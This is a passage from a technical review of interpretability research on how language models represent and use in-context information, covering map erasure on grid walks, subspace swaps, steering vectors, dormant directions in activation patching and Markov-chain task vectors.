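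Neither poor accuracy nor degraded geometry shows that the map is inert. A model could use the map and still answer incorrectly, for instance by moving in the wrong direction. Calling the map inert means claiming that it has no causal effect on the model's answers, and Lepori and colleagues did not test this by editing hidden states.

### From GPT-5 to later models

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Most did well at giving the next word of a walk. On the new-rule task, some reached reasonable accuracy for one and two steps along a line, but all failed on grids.

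Both Gemini models scored near 100% with written coordinates, so the rule was not the obstacle here either. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though a model can do that without knowing where each word goes. Telling them the grid's size and that the examples linked positions on it improved accuracy, but not to 100%. Cutting the written reasoning to 128 tokens often lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, while removing it sometimes greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

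These results come from 2025 models. In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported much better performance on the two-step task, including on grids, when the prompt also contained complete worked problems. Each worked problem had its own walk, rule examples, correct answer and a different placement of the words, so the model could not copy positions from one problem to the next. All nine models they tested improved. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 worked problems, even though the experimenters told it to answer without explanation and limited its replies to 16 tokens.

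Some of the improvement comes from elimination. In the Qwen3 models, accuracy was nearly as high when Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the map but leaves the examples intact. Shuffling clearly lowered accuracy in the closed models. The researchers also measured accuracy in only the cases where a model chose one of the three words that elimination leaves. It was above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and it rose substantially in the closed models as they saw more worked problems.

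Models can therefore answer new questions about a map they have inferred, at least after seeing how such problems work. Lepori and colleagues had earlier tried to help Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 in a similar way and failed, but they used only three worked problems, all on the same map.

In the open models, the worked problems did not improve the map. Probes recovered it from the final walk equally well with 0 or 32 worked problems, and the Dirichlet energy stayed about the same. But the map moved to different directions in the hidden states, and the words in the rule examples reflected it more closely. In the middle and later layers, the last token's attention also shifted from the rule examples toward the walk.

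### Erasing the map from the walk

Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the states of the words in the final walk. They trained a probe to find the two or four directions that best showed which words were neighbours, removed the differences between words along those directions, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed an equally large amount along random directions. This was stricter than Ransome's control, whose random directions contained almost nothing to remove.

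The table shows how much each edit lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on the 4×4 grid.

| Model | No worked problems, map erased | No worked problems, random directions | 16 worked problems, map erased | 16 worked problems, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

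Erasing the map did more harm relative to the control with worked problems than without them. This was true in all 15 comparisons, across three models and five maps, and the difference was significant in 12. It arose mostly because the control became less harmful, which happened in all 15 comparisons. The harm from erasing the map rose in eight and fell in seven.

Erasing the map did more harm than the random control edit in only one of the 15 cases without worked problems, but in nine with 16 worked problems. This fits the idea that the map plays little specific part in the original task and a modest part once the model has seen how to use it. The effects are small, though. A drop of 0.1 in log-probability lowers the probability by about a tenth.

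### A swap that could test "inert"

Erasing the map shows whether the answer gets worse, while swapping in a different map can show whether the answer changes to the one that map would give. Suppose the correct answer to "city" is "wing", and neither "wing" nor "lamp" appears in the rule examples. A second prompt is identical except that "wing" and "lamp" are exchanged everywhere in the walk, so its correct answer is "lamp".

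Copying the complete states of the walk from the second prompt into the first would be almost the same as changing the text. A better test would replace only the part of each state that lies in the map's subspace. Each occurrence of "wing" or "lamp" in the first prompt would then keep its identity but take the position that word has in the second. If the model uses these positions, its answer should change from "wing" to "lamp".

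An unchanged answer would support calling the map inert, but only if the same kind of edit worked when the model was continuing a walk. The model must also solve the unedited problem much more often than it would by guessing, or there is no reliable answer to change. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 probably don't, so an open model that has seen worked problems would be a better choice.

The closest existing experiment, in *Belief or Circuitry?*, copied the last word's state between grid and ring prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and measured only the next word. A version that added a few formatting tokens after the walk, and copied the states of the walk's words instead of the last token's, would test delayed use.

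Researchers would also need to find the map's subspace separately for each kind of prompt. Probes that Matsutani and colleagues trained on prompts with worked problems failed on prompts without them. The same edit can even have opposite effects in different contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering along a "factuality" direction pushed a model towards answering yes in an empty prompt, but had the opposite effect after a long conversation about chakras.

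### A subspace for familiar concepts

Swaps give much clearer evidence that a model uses a representation when the context calls for something the model already knows. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reverse dictionary task. The prompt gives demonstrations that pair a description with a word, such as "a tool for driving nails ⇒ hammer", then ends with a new description, such as "a vehicle with two wheels and pedals ⇒". The materials covered 1,854 everyday objects. Llama 3.1 70B named the right object 74.56% of the time with one demonstration and 87.95% with 24.

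From the last token's states, Xu and colleagues extracted a subspace in which the middle and late layers arranged the objects in nearly the same way. It has about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. They then corrupted the demonstrated descriptions, the demonstrated words or the query, and restored only the part of the last token's state in this subspace. The normalised effects, measured in log-probability with 24 demonstrations, were:

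| What they corrupted | Peak recovery | Approximate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated descriptions | 90.92% | 40 |
| Demonstrated words | 87.81% | 40 |
| Query description | 98.15% | 42 |

Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less. Removing the conceptual subspace from an intact run lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, cutting the probability to less than 37% of its original value. The model could still often answer, so it must have other ways of doing so. Deleting everything except the subspace left performance almost unchanged at most layers.

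In the most demanding test, Xu and colleagues moved a difference between concepts from one context to another. They took the difference between the states for two objects, say a bicycle and a hammer, in a prompt with one set of demonstrations. They then rotated it to fit a prompt with different demonstrations, using a rotation learned from other objects, and added it to the state for "hammer" in that prompt. At layer 44, this shifted the log-odds towards "bicycle" by 17.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 27 million. A difference taken from the same context worked only slightly better.

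So the model uses this subspace to produce its answer. The first two rows of the table are weaker evidence about what the demonstrations contribute, because the intact and corrupted prompts ended in the same query and the restored state may already have contained the correct object by layer 40. A dummy query, like the one Hendel and colleagues used for task vectors, would show whether the subspace also carries the task. The effects were weaker in smaller models, where the information may be less concentrated in one subspace.

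### Reusing noise from the context

A network can also learn to answer counterfactual questions about examples in its prompt. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on examples of the form $y = \beta x + u$, where the slope $\beta$ is the same throughout a prompt and the noise $u$ differs between examples. After the examples, an index $z$ selects one of them, and the network must predict what its $y$ would have been with a different $x$:

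$$y^{\text{CF}} = \beta x^{\text{CF}} + u_z = y_z + \beta\,(x^{\text{CF}} - x_z)$$

Recovering the noise from an observed example is called noise abduction. Suppose $\beta = 2$. The example $x = 1$, $y = 2.5$ has noise 0.5, and the example $x = 3$, $y = 5.8$ has noise −0.2. If the new $x$ is 4, the right answer is 8.5 when the index selects the first example and 7.8 when it selects the second.

The main network had 12 layers and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts. Its error fell as the number of examples in the prompt grew, and Miller and colleagues describe it as near optimal. Networks with attention but no perceptrons also learned the task, while those with only perceptrons stayed at an error of about 169, the variance of the target, because they could not use the examples. Among networks with eight attention heads in total, those with the heads spread over four or eight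 layers did best. A network with all eight in one layer did no better with 50 examples than with one.

The variance of 169 is an easy baseline to beat. The noise in this setup has a variance of only 1, so a network that learned the slope and the average noise but ignored the index would have an error of about 1. Most of the drop from 169 comes from learning the slope rather than reusing the noise.

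The tests with other functions, which used eight-layer networks and 35 examples, have the same problem. The third column below, calculated from the published settings, gives the error of a predictor that uses the exact slope and the exact average noise but not the noise of the selected example.

| Function | Variance of target | Error if noise is ignored | Error of attention-only network | Error of full network |
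|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.3144 | At most 0.0059 | 0.0186 | 0.0058 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0355 | At most 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Multiplicative noise | 0.7888 | About 0.046 | 0.0671 | 0.0437 |

The errors are close to or above those of a predictor that ignores the noise, although Miller and colleagues stress that they are 10 to 70 times below the variance. The multiplicative case is the most telling because the exact answer, $y_z x^{\text{CF}} / x_z$, doesn't even require the slope, yet the full network's error is barely lower than that predictor's. A simple check for all these tasks would be to change only the index, which in the example above should move the prediction from 8.5 to 7.8.

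Miller and colleagues extended the task to simulated populations of predators and prey, where a network had to continue a second history with the same random noise as the first. They call these results preliminary. They did not swap hidden states in any of their experiments, so even a perfect score would not show that the network represents the noise separately. It could instead copy $y_z$ and add a correction, as the equation shows.

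### Why the tasks give different results

Training is the clearest difference between these tasks. The networks in the noise experiments were trained on thousands of batches of exactly the problem they later solved. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 had probably never been trained to infer a grid from a walk and then apply a rule to it. Worked problems in the prompt make up for a little of this missing training, which may be why they help without improving the map.

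The reverse dictionary also requires much less from the context. Llama 3.1 70B learned during training what a bicycle is and how it differs from a hammer, so the demonstrations only have to show that it should turn a description into a word. In the grid task, every word's position is new, and the model has to combine two moves in a consistent direction.

The information is also in different places. The conceptual subspace is at the last token, where the model produces its answer, while the map is in the states of the walk's words and, in Llama 3.1 8B, is clearest in late layers. An attention head can only read what earlier layers have computed at other positions, so a later token could retrieve a map like this only near the end of the computation, with few layers left to apply a rule. Coordinates written in the prompt avoid this problem because they are available from the first layer.

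Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the map available to earlier layers might help the model use it. An experimenter could test this by copying the late-layer states of the walk's words into earlier layers at the same positions and checking whether accuracy on the two-step rule improves.

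## What a successful swap says about location

A successful swap shows that a state is sufficient to restore a task, and removing the state from an intact run tests whether it is necessary. Even if the state is both sufficient and necessary, it doesn't follow that the model stores the task information there.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the French task reaches the last layers by two routes, A and B. Let $a$ be 1 if route A carries the task and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b$ the same way for route B. Suppose also that the logit of "chaud" rises by $4 \max(a, b)$, so one active route is enough to produce the full increase.

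| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Rise in the logit of "chaud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot :" alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "hot :" with A patched in | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| "hot :" with B patched in | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| French demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| French demonstrations, A ablated | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| French demonstrations, B ablated | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| French demonstrations, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching either route, A or B, restores the full effect, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. A researcher who tested only A would therefore conclude that the task is located there if they used patching, but that A is irrelevant if they used ablation.

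Ablating A alone would also change nothing if route B were only a backup, with $b = 0$ until A is ablated. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention this possibility in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can ablate A while holding B at its value from the intact run. The logit stays high if B was active all along and falls if B was a backup.

Information can also be divided between places instead of duplicated. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word's state alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word's state still came from the original review.

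Storage is harder to establish because a state that passes every patching and ablation test may only be passing something on. In the running example, the evidence for French starts at "grand" and "tôt", and the fact that "hot" is "chaud" in French must come from the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for the weights behind a behaviour by copying weights instead of states. They take a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, and move the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained model into the base model. The input stays the same. The component's score is

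$$E = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

where $F$ measures how closely a chosen hidden state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. Sun and colleagues conclude that early components are the likely sources of this signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into text. Patching states alone could give the middle heads credit for what the early components supply. But the score covers only what training changed. A component with identical weights in both models scores zero, even if neither could follow an instruction without it.

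### Vectors that work but can't be read

A vector can also steer the model at a layer where the answer is not yet readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares steering with reading on 12 tasks, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but each is the average last-token state with demonstrations minus the average without them, rather than a sum of attention head outputs. The steering score is the accuracy at the best layer and steering strength.

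For reading, Nadaf passed middle-layer states through the model's final matrix, a method called the logit lens. The lens reads an answer if the correct token is among the ten highest-scoring ones. Nadaf set the threshold for success at 10% of examples for both steering and reading. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, ten passed only steering, three passed only reading and one passed neither. (Another table in the paper puts 14 combinations in the steering-only group.)

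For plurals in the base Llama model, adding the vector works best at layer 8, while the lens can first read the answer at layer 24 in runs without the vector. Across the cases where both measures exist, the median gap is 12 layers and the largest is 26. The first measure concerns a task instruction and the second a finished answer, so the gap is not a distance between two copies of the task. Nadaf takes the gap as a sign that the vector starts a process that needs many layers to complete, which fits Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors stop working when added late.

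The claim that some answers are unreadable at every layer is weaker. Steering with the best prompt wording made the base Llama model name the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens recovered it at most 5.6% of the time. But after the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the low figure mostly shows that the model would not have named the capital next without the vector.

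Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, and for capitals in the same model it still read at most 7.8% of the answers. This is hard to reconcile with steering's 88% accuracy, because any answer that the model writes immediately must be readable after the last layer. The scoring may explain the difference. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens is scored only on the answer's first token in the next position, so it may miss some answers that arrive a token or two late.

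Whether an answer is readable also depends on the decoder. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe on the ten steering-only combinations, and it recovered the answer in five of them. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe scored 91%, compared with 8% for the lens and 35% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For object colours, the probe scored 82–88% across the six models, but the control scored 88–99%, so the probe had probably learned only which colours are common.

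### A dormant direction

Swapping part of a state between two prompts can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that part. Makelov and colleagues explain this with two directions. The first differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The second, which is dormant, would affect later layers if it changed, but it has the same value in both prompts.

Let each state be two numbers, one per direction. The French prompt gives $h_s = (1, 0)$ and the antonym prompt gives $h_b = (-1, 0)$. Later layers read only the second number, and a positive value favours "chaud". Swapping the whole state changes nothing, because the second number is 0 in both. Now swap only the part along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

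$$h_b + v v^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model favours "chaud". The swap took a difference in the direction that later layers ignore and wrote part of it into the dormant direction. The new state is at right angles to both original states.

Swapping the remaining part, along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0, -1)$, which pushes the output equally far the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove more generally that, for small changes, the effects of swapping parts at right angles add up to the effect of swapping the whole state, here $1 + (-1) = 0$. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

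A misleading subspace can easily arise among the neurons inside a perceptron layer. If the layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its output matrix discards at least three quarters of the directions in neuron space. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading subspace in most perceptron layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They think swaps in the residual stream itself are less prone to the problem.

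Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Using distributed alignment search, which finds a subspace by training, they identified a direction in one perceptron layer that seemed to encode the position of a name. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that did carry the position, and confirmed it with experiments on the mechanism as well as the output.

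The same problem affects fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in a layer's weights. Such a change could make a model place the Louvre in Rome by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the museum's location. This may explain why other researchers found that fact edits work whether or not the edited weights seem to contain the fact.

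Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves give another description that fits the geometry, in which both diagonals carry the information but their effects normally cancel out, and the swap changes only one of them. On this view, the swap reveals something the model already represents. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs. The swap's output can't show which description is right, because the output would be the same under both.

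### Searches that reward large effects

Training a subspace to change the output makes such cases more likely. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined this gap at the last token's final state, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On the film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a single trained direction had three times the effect of swapping the whole state.

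Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the input. This removed most of the excess. With the usual objective, the search also found effects at places in the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. A trained swap can therefore suggest the wrong location, and Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole-state swap beside it.

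Edited states may also lie outside the range the model normally produces, like $(0, 1)$ in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can produce such states and thereby activate hidden pathways. Whole-state swaps carry some of this risk too. A French state at the final colon is normal in a French prompt, but no ordinary prompt combines it with the states of antonym demonstrations.

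As a remedy, Bao and colleagues propose training the swap to reproduce the source prompt's whole next-token distribution instead of maximising the probability of one answer. Like Tanyel and Ayvaz's objective, this constrains only the output, so an abnormal state that gives a normal output could still satisfy it. A researcher could check the state directly by comparing its distance from the nearest recorded states with the usual distances among those states.

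### Swaps with a calculated answer

A stronger test is to predict the exact probabilities that a swap should produce. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) did this in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence came from one of $K$ ten-state chains. When $K$ is small, the network memorises all the chains, and the context only has to show which one is generating the sequence.

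In these networks, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages the pairs. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector, although it is an attention layer's output, not a whole residual-stream state. The second perceptron combines the average with the current state to predict the next one.

They recorded the average on a sequence A and inserted it while the network processed a sequence B. If it carries the task and nothing else, the network should infer the chain from A but continue from the current state in B:

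$$P(\text{next} = y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid A)\, T_k(y \mid s_B)$$

Here $P(k \mid A)$ is the probability that chain $k$ generated A, $s_B$ is the current state in B, and $T_k$ gives the chain's transition probabilities.

Suppose chain 1 moves from state x to state y 90% of the time, and chain 2 does so 20% of the time. From state z, they move to y 30% and 60% of the time, respectively. Sequence A ends in z and is 95% likely to have come from chain 1, while sequence B ends in x and clearly comes from chain 2.

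| What the swap transfers | Predicted probability of y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The task from A | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865 |
| The finished prediction from A | 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315 |

In a network trained on 128 chains, the output after the swap closely resembled the second kind of prediction. Gibson and colleagues compared full probability distributions across the sequence, which are much harder to match by chance than the single most likely word.

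Even this result doesn't mean that the swapped vector stores the rule. Linear decoders showed that the vector mainly identifies the chain and doesn't record how often each pair of states occurred, so the transition probabilities must come from the weights. In a simplified version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the second perceptron cut the number of chains the network could usefully memorise by about a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first perceptron made almost no difference.

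The location also depends on training. With more than about 94 chains, the same architecture first learns an induction head and switches to the memorised chains only after longer training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that it never switches above roughly 7,000 chains.

### A transfer test fixed in advance

Exact calculations like this are rarely possible for large language models, but a researcher can still fix the expected answers and success criteria before seeing the results. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents an operation in a form that transfers between kinds of symbol. The symbols were the numbers 0–15, the letters a–p and the four-digit binary strings. The operations were "next", "previous" and "mirror image".

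Shan took the model's state for the number 3 under "previous" and subtracted its state for 3 under "next". Shan then added the difference to the state for the letter "i" under "next", which should change the answer from "j" to "h". The receiving item was always five places further along than the source item, so the edit couldn't succeed by copying a finished answer. The number before 3 corresponds to "c", not "h".

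Shan defined 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations, and required each to pass on two separate datasets. Only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters passed on both, and only with one wording. On the second dataset, only six combinations met the required accuracy before any edit, so most of the failures don't show that the operation can't transfer.

For the successful combination, a score of 1 means that the edit fully reproduced the effect of changing the operation in the prompt:

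| Edit | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operations | 0.55 |
| Difference for other operations, same length | 0.29 |
| Random directions, same length | 0.03 |
| Edits that should change nothing | 0 |

The controls rule out the size of the edit and faults in the patching procedure as explanations for the result. The result is also unlikely to be luck, even after correcting for the 36 combinations tested ($p = 0.007$). A second software package gave the same numbers, which checks the code but adds no new evidence about the model.

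About half of the recovery remains when the operations are wrong, possibly because some of these edits also subtract the state for "next". That could make "j" less likely without making "h" more likely, and the score would still rise because it depends on the difference between the two.

Shan also calls the effect input-dependent because each number supplied its own difference. But Shan ran no control using a different number's difference or the average difference across numbers, and either might have worked just as well. The edit succeeded at layers 20 and 21 of 28, just before the finished answer began to transfer. Shan didn't remove anything from those layers while the model performed the operation normally, so the test gives no evidence that the model needs what they contain.
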